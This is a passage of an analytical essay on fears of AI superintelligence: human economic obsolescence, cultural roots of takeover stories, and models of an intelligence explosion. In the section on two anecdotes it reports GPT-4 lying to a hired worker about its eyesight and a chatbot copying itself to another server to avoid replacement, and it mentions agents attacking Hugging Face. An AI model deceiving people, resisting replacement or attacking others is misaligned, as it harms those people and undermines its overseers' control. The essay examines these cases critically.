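An obvious objection is that most pensioners no longer work, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers on whom the state still depends, and that nobody has seen a state honour the votes of a whole population it did not need. Both points are right, so the example gives some hope but doesn't settle the matter.

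Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their power. Mass unemployment might interrupt this process by causing riots, bans or a slump in which nobody could afford to build the next data centre. However, a government with enough obedient machines might withstand the riots.

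### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the future to countries that depend on oil or other natural resources. A government that taxes its people's work benefits when they are healthy, educated and free to start businesses, but one that sells oil can neglect them and still be rich. Drago and Laine expect AI to affect governments and companies everywhere in the same way.

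Equatorial Guinea fits this pattern. It began exporting large amounts of oil in the 1990s and for a time had one of the highest average incomes in Africa, but most of its people stayed poor, and the same president has ruled since 1979. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a fund for the whole country. The contrast suggests that sudden wealth does the most harm where citizens already have little power.

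AI could nevertheless be worse than oil. An oil-rich ruler still needs engineers to run the wells and soldiers to guard the palace, so he has to keep at least these people content. If machines did both jobs, he would need hardly anyone.

Drago and Laine think that large firms would shed office workers from the bottom up, which they call "pyramid replacement". They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. Most firms would first stop hiring beginners, then lay off junior staff at the next downturn, and later managers, until in a few firms a machine replaced even the chief executive. They admit that the last stage is speculative and that laws, unions, cautious managers and the value of personal contact could slow the process.

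They also do not think the curse is inevitable. They would strengthen defences against AI catastrophes, so that fear does not become an excuse for concentrating power. They would also make institutions more democratic and develop AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. Such AI would delay replacement, but people would keep their jobs only while a person using AI does better than the AI alone. For the longer term, they want everyone to control some AI of their own, which would make people owners and not just workers.

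### People and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that machines might displace human workers as they had displaced horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States first grew, from about four million in 1840 to more than 21 million in 1900. Railways increased the demand for them, because horses still had to haul goods to and from the stations. The number on farms peaked at about 26 million in the late 1910s. Then lorries and tractors replaced them, and by 1960 only about three million were left, a fall of nearly 90 per cent.

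By 1900, machines had been creating more work for horses for sixty years, and there were figures to prove it. This lasted only as long as there was pulling that machines could not do.

Horses could not benefit from the tractor because they owned nothing. People own things and can vote and buy what they want, so they could lose their jobs and still live well, like the woman who could not compete with a cooking machine but could live on the rent from her land.

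Each of these advantages has limits. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of the country's private wealth, so most people could not live on what they have. Customers have influence only while they have an income. Voters could make up for both by taxing the owners of machines and sharing out the money, but billions of people live in countries without free elections. Even in a democracy, a law that guarantees everyone an income is easiest to win while employers and governments still need people and strikes can still hurt them.

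### What has happened to jobs so far

Overall, employers still need people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample rose about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose about 4 per cent even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that a language model could take over or speed up.

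Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their number fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three, so the exposed group was about 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the fall came mostly in jobs where AI does tasks in place of people rather than assisting them.

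This looks like the first stage of Drago and Laine's pyramid, but it may have other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, parts of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. The economist David Deming, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says the decline began about six months before ChatGPT and suspects remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains after they account for remote work, while other researchers find that doing so weakens the link with AI.

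*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers American graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Their unemployment did not jump compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The result was the same when the count included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

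Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation, but she is not unemployed. That would be a real loss to her, but it would not mean that society had no use for her.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced workers would rise because firms would want them to supervise the AI, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too.

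The survey also included an experiment that randomly assigned managers to imagine needing extra help with either standard tasks or tasks that called for judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers in the second group were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. All the managers were answering about imagined and future decisions, and they may act differently when they have a real vacancy.

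The evidence therefore concerns young people's chances in some jobs, mostly office jobs. It does not show that people in general are becoming unnecessary for work.

### Whether new work will appear

Many economists expect demand for human work to survive AI because it survived earlier machines. About two in five American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than two in a hundred do now, but other jobs replaced the lost ones. Machines made food cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things, which other workers had to make.

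Automation can even increase employment in the trade it affects. Suppose that AI lets translators work twice as fast and the price of a translation halves. If customers order three times as many translations, employment rises from 100 translators to 150. If they order only 20 per cent more, it falls to 60, and the other 40 translators need new work to appear elsewhere.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which follows American employment from 1978 onwards, argues that job losses show up before job creation because much of the new employment builds up through successive groups of new firms. If so, early job losses among young people would be a poor guide to whether more jobs are eventually lost or created.

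But past recoveries depended on people doing the new work better than machines could. Farm workers found jobs in factories and offices because a tractor cannot assemble a radio or answer a letter. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. A machine that can do nearly any mental task could take the new jobs as well as the old ones, and copying a trained program is much faster than retraining a person.

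The disagreement is thus partly about whether there will still be work that machines cannot do. Drago and Laine cite economic modelling by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over more tasks. In another scenario from that modelling, the share of tasks that machines cannot do falls sharply and then stops falling, and wages drop but later recover.

Some work may also remain because customers want a person to do it. Computers have played better chess than any human for over twenty years, yet people still watch human grandmasters and pay them to teach. Nurses, priests and actors might keep their jobs for the same reason. This demand comes mostly from people, though, so such jobs would provide a living only while enough people had money to spend on them.

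## The view that the fear comes from stories and human history

Some critics think the whole fear of superintelligence is really about people. In their view, those who imagine machines conquering or discarding humanity are drawing on what humans have done to one another, or on plots from books and films. If they are right, the fear reflects human history fairly well but is a poor guide to what machines would do.

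### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope for much longer lives (immortality), and fear losing their identity (inhumanity).
- They hope for a life free of work (ease), and fear becoming redundant (obsolescence).
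- They hope that machines will satisfy their desires (gratification), and fear that humans will become redundant to one another (alienation).
- They hope for power over others (dominance), and fear that the machines will turn against them (uprising).

Whether people hope for a machine or fear it depends largely on who controls it. A machine that does all the laundry spares its owner a chore but takes work from people who wash clothes for a living. An army of robots that can defeat any enemy could also defeat its owners. Cave and Dihal add that these hopes and fears may have little to do with real technology but still affect how people build and regulate it.

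Their scheme has no obvious place for the paperclip machine, which neither serves people nor rebels against them. The works they studied were also mainly Western and in English. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* offers a gendered reading of the same hopes and fears. Its title plays on "Helen O'Loy", a 1938 story in which two men build a perfect wife.

### Slaves, workers and colonies

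People have imagined intelligent machines since at least the *Iliad*, according to a Royal Society report on stories about AI. In Homer's poem, the god Hephaestus has maidservants made of gold. Aristotle wrote in the fourth century BC that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. He saw the machine as a substitute for a slave, and slave-owners have always had to worry about revolt. In 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue rose against the French planters, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. On this reading, stories of robot rebellion express the slave-owner's fear of revolt.

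In another reading, the robot is a factory worker. Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* three years after the Russian Revolution, and his robots issue a manifesto. But people also imagine themselves as workers replaced by machines. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes newspaper reports from Turing's day predicting that thinking machines would leave most humans as "moronic button-pushers" serving an "aristocracy of super-minds". The reporters were evidently thinking about social class as well as computers.

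One version of this view traces the fear to colonial conquest. In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells asked his readers to remember what Europeans had done to the Tasmanians before judging his Martians too harshly. People who expect superior machines to treat humans as empires treated conquered peoples are making a similar comparison.

These readings help to explain why the plots feel familiar, but the comparisons imply different things about machines. Enslaved people revolted because they already wanted to be free, whereas Čapek's robots want nothing until Dr Gall alters them. The comparison with slavery therefore assumes that machines would have wishes of their own, which is the point in dispute. Conquest is a more awkward precedent for the critics, because many settlers wanted the land and did not hate the people they took it from. That motive is much closer to Bostrom's argument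 about resources than to the films.

### The machine as a corporation

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the feared machine is modelled on a company. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to pick more and more, until it destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields.

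Chiang argued that the feared superintelligence behaves like a technology start-up, which pursues its goal single-mindedly, grows exponentially and destroys every competitor. He argued that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that people could as easily picture a benevolent genie, or a mathematician proving theorems too abstract for anyone else to follow, yet people in Silicon Valley picture "no-holds-barred capitalism". Salon (2017) quotes his conclusion that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

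Chiang's reasoning may well explain why the idea appeals to billionaires, but it can't explain where the idea came from, since Butler was a sheep farmer when he wrote his letter and Good was a statistician. A reply on the blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), compares Chiang's reasoning to an argument that because fusion power stations resemble stars, stars are the real fusion power stations and nobody will ever build the other kind.

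The economist Glen Weyl goes further than Chiang and thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). This view has some merit, since a company can design an airliner that no single employee could. But a company needs customers, and it consists of people who have families and consciences. If its directors decided to cover the Earth with strawberries, the staff would stop coming to work. A machine that ran without people would not be restrained in this way, so the comparison gives Musk's side some support. It suggests that a powerful organisation can do great harm pursuing a narrow goal even while humans are running it.

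### Dominance as an evolved trait

In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker traces the fear to a mistaken analogy. Humans have tamed or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated others, so people assume that a smarter machine would do the same to them. Pinker answers that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and does not supply the goal. He compares the fear to expecting jet planes to seize cattle because they fly better than eagles. Humans like to dominate their rivals, he argues, because their brains were shaped by natural selection, which is competitive.

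The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made the same case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence, and that machines have no survival instinct because they never had to evolve.

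Elephants are good evidence that intelligence does not always bring a love of power. This is consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals. Bostrom disagrees with Pinker about whether a machine with no love of power would still seek it as a means to something else. An article for Human Progress replies that Bostrom's argument also likens machines to evolved organisms, because the goals of a properly designed AI are conditional and under outside control. But Bostrom is worried about machines that are not properly designed.

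Pinker considers such failures and calls the scenarios self-refuting. They require, he says, people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. The second objection does not apply to Häggström's version of the paperclip machine, which understands people perfectly well but does not care what they want. Whether the first holds depends on how careful companies are. Pinker also wrote that he knew of no project to build an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, but several companies now say this is their aim.

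Natural selection might also act on machines. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on this question, describes the optimists as thinking that evolved minds from a distant galaxy might threaten humanity but minds that humans made would not. But companies copy the AI systems that customers like and abandon the rest, which is a kind of selection. As Butler saw, it mostly favours usefulness, though it could also favour systems good at making customers unwilling to give them up.

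### Two stories and their transcripts

The science writer Amanda Gefter looked into two popular anecdotes in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told one of them on television. In his telling, the language model GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, the puzzle a website uses to keep out robots, so it hired a worker through the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight.

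The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, and had given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. When it went off track, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas, but the model came up with the lie about its eyesight itself. Harari's version closely follows the one that OpenAI published, which left out the researchers' instructions.

The other anecdote came from Geoffrey Hinton, who told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server. He took this as a sign that such systems want to survive. Gefter found that researchers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost", then shown it an email saying its replacement would not. When she asked Hinton about this, he relied instead on the argument from instrumental convergence.

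Gefter put this to two scientists. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to it much as Gallow did, but with a cup of coffee in place of his quart of milk. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thinks that an AI would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps maintaining itself. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works and loses its skills when it rests, and so might ask whether a job could wait until the next day.

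Gefter is right that both anecdotes became more frightening when the tellers left out the humans. But two transcripts are far too little evidence for her conclusion that there is no reason to fear an AI developing a will to live unless people tell it to. Di Paolo explains what it would take for a machine to mind being switched off, but Hinton's argument doesn't require it to mind. Mitchell herself warned that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

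### Prophets and companies

Some critics find religious themes in the idea. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian end-time stories. In those stories, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and look forward to new bodies, which in the modern version are machines. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, mocks this sense of expectation with the heading "The AGI Coming is Nigh!"

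The likeness is real, but a warning about an approaching asteroid would also involve the end of the world and a call to act before it is too late. The failed dates, including Good's, are better evidence. They are a reason to distrust anyone's timetable, but not to conclude that the event will never happen.

Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, worried more that the belief could make people lose their income by making them seem unnecessary when they are not. Translation programs worked by matching new text against examples from millions of human translators, and needed fresh examples every day because news and slang keep changing. Companies nonetheless presented the program as a mind that worked by itself, so nobody paid the translators for their examples. Lanier compared this to building pyramids for a god when the priests are the ones who benefit.

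O'Sullivan makes a similar charge against the AI companies in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He argues that executives who warn of a godlike machine while racing to build one make themselves look indispensable, which lets them demand vast investment and little oversight. Meanwhile, the public hears less about the algorithms that direct warehouse workers' every movement, or about the people who view violent and abusive material all day so that AI can learn to filter it. He grants that writers on superintelligence have clarified some questions about control.

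Executives may well profit from the fear, but they did not invent it. Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, and the profit motive does not easily explain why people give up their jobs to issue the same warning. The literary scholar Michael Falk makes a less cynical version of the complaint. His *Artificial Stupidity* (2020) diagnoses "Frankenstein Syndrome", a fascination with superhuman machines that distracts people from stupid ones. His example is an image-recognition program that confidently assigns every picture to one of 1,000 categories because it cannot detect when none applies.

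The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the story of superintelligence does harm by influencing the people who build AI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) calls recursive self-improvement a "trope" that futurists have peddled since the 1960s, and denies that anyone knows how to build a superintelligence. But he argues that people who believe they are in a race for the most powerful technology ever care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames this belief for the experiments in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. He compares the experiments to releasing a fleet of untested self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest.

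The idea is sixty years old, which is not evidence for or against it. Newport's point about the builders does not require the idea to be false. Engineers who believed in a superintelligence could be reckless whether or not one was possible, and their recklessness would matter much more if it was. Newport and Pinker are on the same side, but this point is in tension with Pinker's reassurance, which relies on engineers who test things properly.

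### What surveys and experiments have measured

Many of these critics assume that stories shape what the public believes. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about the four hopes and four fears. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI rated each statement twice, once from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and once from 1 (unlikely) to 10 (likely). The table shows the results for the two pairs most relevant to humans being unnecessary, and counts only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

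| Statement | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI might make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| AI might replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| AI might strengthen our military power (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

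Obsolescence was the best-known idea and, with alienation, the one that worried most people. But Cave and colleagues acknowledge that the statement combined losing a job with losing friends, so it is unclear which people had in mind. The "uprising" statement describes computers becoming more powerful than people but does not mention an uprising. Someone can expect computers to gain that power and still expect them to be kind, like Banks's Minds.

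The survey provides little evidence that fiction influenced people's views of AI. A quarter of the people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, which films may partly explain. But only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and they mentioned the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* more often than *The Terminator*. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of the uprising idea (39 per cent against 47), although tabloid newspapers often put a picture of the Terminator beside harmless news about AI. People may forget where they first met an idea, so a survey like this cannot rule out that fiction influenced them.

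Young and Carpenter (2018), in "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?", asked Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Those who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. This alone does not show that the films changed their minds, because people who already distrust machines may be more drawn to such films. But Young and Carpenter also ran an experiment in which they reminded some people, chosen at random, of popular films before asking for their opinion. The reminder strengthened the link among the keenest viewers, so it evidently affected how some fans answered, but it did not turn the public as a whole against the weapons.

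Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This counts against O'Sullivan and Falk with regard to the public, but a headline in an experiment is only brief exposure, and governments and funders might still divide their limited time and money differently.

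In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traces the much greater alarm of September 2026 to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the technology.

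A Blue Rose Research poll dated 9 September, with about 2,300 responses, found that 64 per cent of people thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, and 80 per cent expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. The journalist Joe Weisenthal described the result as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. Franzen notes that the firm is aligned with the Democrats and that a technology think tank has accused its AI polls of asking leading questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. If opinion really moved that fast, the cause must have been the news rather than films, which had not changed in that week.

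Old stories still supplied some of the debate's vocabulary. The Guardian ran its 16 September report on Vice-President JD Vance's dismissal of AI regulation under the words "building Frankenstein". In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Frankenstein is the builder. He abandons his creature, which turns to murder after people reject it. He later destroys the mate he has half finished for it because he fears the pair would found a race that threatened humanity. The novel can serve as a warning about dangerous creatures or about negligent makers, and people who mention it seldom say which they mean. A taste for such stories does not always lead to fear, since Franzen grew up on science fiction and is not worried.

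### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

If someone fears superintelligence only because of *The Terminator*, neither the fear nor its origin is evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. Similarly, when a broken smoke alarm goes off at random, there may or may not be a fire. The danger has to be assessed directly. The five premises of the indifference view concern goals, resources and power, and a person who had never seen a film could examine them.

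Yudkowsky had warned his own side about this in a 2007 essay on what he called generalising from fictional evidence. An author decides what happens in a story, usually to make it exciting, so an event in a film is not an example of anything that has happened. People who would never cite *The Matrix* as proof may still start from it, asking how much the future will differ from the film instead of what is likely.

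The warning applies equally to comforting stories. Zador and LeCun quote Asimov's First Law of Robotics to support the view that machines will serve whatever goals people set. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls the laws a storytelling device and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report refers to them. An article in Persuasion, which dismisses the takeover as a "persistent trope of science fiction", invites readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible it sounds. But plenty of stories end with humanity saved, and a lifetime of hearing them might affect how plausible that sounds.

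To show that fiction distorts judgement, researchers would have to show that it leads people into error, not just that it frightens them. A film that raised someone's estimate of a danger might have brought that estimate closer to the truth. Nobody knows the true probability of a machine takeover, so the best test is one that can reveal errors in people's judgement whether or not a takeover ever happens.

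The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised such a test in the 1980s. They asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The added detail made a better story, and the second group gave the higher probability, even though the powers could also break off relations without an invasion.

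Researchers could ask one group how likely it is that an AI will kill a million people by 2050, and another how likely it is that an AI will become conscious, turn on its makers and kill a million people by 2050. They could make the same comparison for a happy ending, with and without a hero who reaches the off switch in time. If people rated the more detailed stories as more likely, and did so more often after watching a film with the same plot, the film would have distorted their judgement.

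## Whether an intelligence explosion is likely

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not show that each improvement would come faster than the last. A simple model shows why this matters. Let a machine's capability be the amount of AI research it does in a month. Suppose its first doubling takes 24 months and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. If k is less than 1, any number of doublings fits within 24 ÷ (1 − k) months.

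Eliezer Yudkowsky described one such case in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. People were then doubling the speed of computers about every two years. If computers did the research themselves, each doubling would also double the speed of research, so the first would take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the fourth three. In this case k is 0.5, and the whole series is over in 48 months. But this assumes that the twentieth doubling takes no more work than the first, and in most fields progress gets harder. If the next doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, and the machines now do twice as much work a month, it takes 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.9 times as long.

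| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | k | Time for ten doublings | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 | 4 years | All doublings fit within 48 months |
| 1.8 times as much | 0.9 | 13 years | All doublings fit within 20 years |
| Twice as much | 1 | 20 years | Exponential growth at a steady rate |
| 2.2 times as much | 1.1 | 32 years | Progress keeps slowing down |

Ten doublings multiply capability about a thousandfold. A fairly small difference in how fast research gets harder can determine whether progress explodes or slows down, and that difference would be hard to notice at first. The first three doublings take 65 months if each takes 90% as long as the one before (k = 0.9), and 72 months if they all take the same time (k = 1). No real machine could keep doubling forever, so in practice an explosion means a long run of ever quicker doublings that ends at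 some physical limit.

### What sets k

The model assumes that machines do all the research. Suppose instead that people do 75 units of research a month and machines do 25, and that the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. Doubling the machines' capability raises the total only from 100 units to 125, so k is 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, and progress slows unless the company hires more people or buys more computers. If machines did all the research, the total would double and k would be 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Progress could therefore switch from slowing down to exploding only because machines had taken over more of the work.

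*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best estimates of how much harder the work gets. Its co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper uses r, roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Once machines do all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If twice as many researchers do twice as much work, these figures correspond to k values of 0.89 and 0.72.

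The first doubling might also take much less than 24 months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard by a factor of 700, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. If the first doubling took nine months, the whole series would take about seven years with a k of 0.89 and less than three with a k of 0.72. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the estimated levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They warn that the data are limited and the model is simplified.

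A shortage of computing power could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, because researchers test ideas by training models. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to, because small experiments only sometimes predict what will work on a large scale. Better chips would help, but factories and data centres take years to build.

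Some experiments also cannot be hurried. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose k is 0.5 but no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings then take 45 months, and every later one takes three. Capability still grows sixteenfold a year after that, although this is no longer an explosion in the mathematical sense.

Work that only people can do sets a different kind of limit on how much machines can speed up research. If people must still do a tenth of the research at their old speed, even infinitely fast machines could make the whole only ten times faster. The limit rises as people's share of the work shrinks, but nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

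Machines may also improve quickly in some fields but not in others. A program can check a proof or time a piece of code within seconds, so an AI can learn from millions of its own attempts, whereas a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An explosion in narrow capabilities could produce an AI that is extraordinary at programming but is not a superintelligence.

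### Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's argument into a formal one in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It has three premises:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as humans.
2. This will lead to AI more intelligent than any human.
3. That will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

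Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two, so his argument does not depend on a sudden leap. He defended the first premise partly by pointing out that blind evolution produced human intelligence, which suggests that engineers could too. He thought the second would hold if people reached human-level AI by a method they could extend, such as writing better programs. He based the third on the assumption that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

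Chalmers knew that this last assumption could fail if returns diminished. But he thought a bigger obstacle was that people or machines might be unwilling to continue, and he made each premise conditional on nothing of this kind intervening. Some AI companies have said they are willing to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it.

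David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that Good and Chalmers had offered far too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. Progress would have to keep accelerating until machines were vastly more intelligent than people, and Thorstad gave several reasons to expect it to slow down first, including that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

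This example can also support the other side. Chips doubled about 20 times over that period, so each doubling took only about 16 per cent more work than the last. If the chips had been doing the research, k would have been 1.16 ÷ 2 = 0.58, well within the explosive range. Companies instead had to hire more people, whose number does not double when chips improve. Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out an explosion if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research, though chips that did their own research would still have needed factories.

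Thorstad also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, gained rating points at a fairly even rate while the computers that ran them became thousands of times faster. Still, those steady gains took programs from losing to amateurs in the 1960s to beating the world champion in 1997. Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion leaves open the possibility that machines could overtake people at everything else in the same gradual way.

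### One machine or a whole economy

An intelligence explosion could happen inside a single company or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a local take-off, in which one project finds a way for its machine to improve itself and passes everyone else within months or even days. He pointed out that natural selection took only a few million years to produce a species that could fly to the moon, with a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. A few insights into how minds work might therefore make an enormous difference, he argued, and a machine that could rewrite itself would not have to wait for evolution.

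Hanson answered that humans owe their success to sharing what they learn. For most of their history, people with modern brains lived by hunting and gathering, and wealth began to grow quickly only when they had accumulated enough useful knowledge. He expected machines to improve in the same way, through many small innovations that spread between firms by trade, imitation and theft, and he therefore expected a project that cut itself off from others to fall behind.

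Hanson thought even a broad take-off would be fast. In an article published the same year, he estimated that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If machines caused another jump of similar size, the economy might double in a week to a month. He and Yudkowsky disagree more about power than speed. In Yudkowsky's scenario, one machine ends up with no serious rivals, while in Hanson's, many machines and their owners grow rich together.

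The AI industry now looks more like Hanson's version. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that an index of AI capabilities from the research organisation Epoch AI put the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI almost level in November 2026. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because his argument is about what happens after machines take over the research. Public comparisons may also miss a growing lead, because companies use some of their best models only internally. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

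### What the AI companies have measured

Most of the direct evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves. Anthropic rates its own research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. Leading a task means completing most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. The index measures how much of the work Claude does, not how fast the models improve, and a company could hand over its easiest research without gaining much speed.

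Anthropic also estimated in its September safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 that progress had become at least 1.5 times as fast, though it did not claim that the speed had doubled, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The company's report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put the figure at 1.7.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises an outside assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of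 test scores, the figure was 1.9. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

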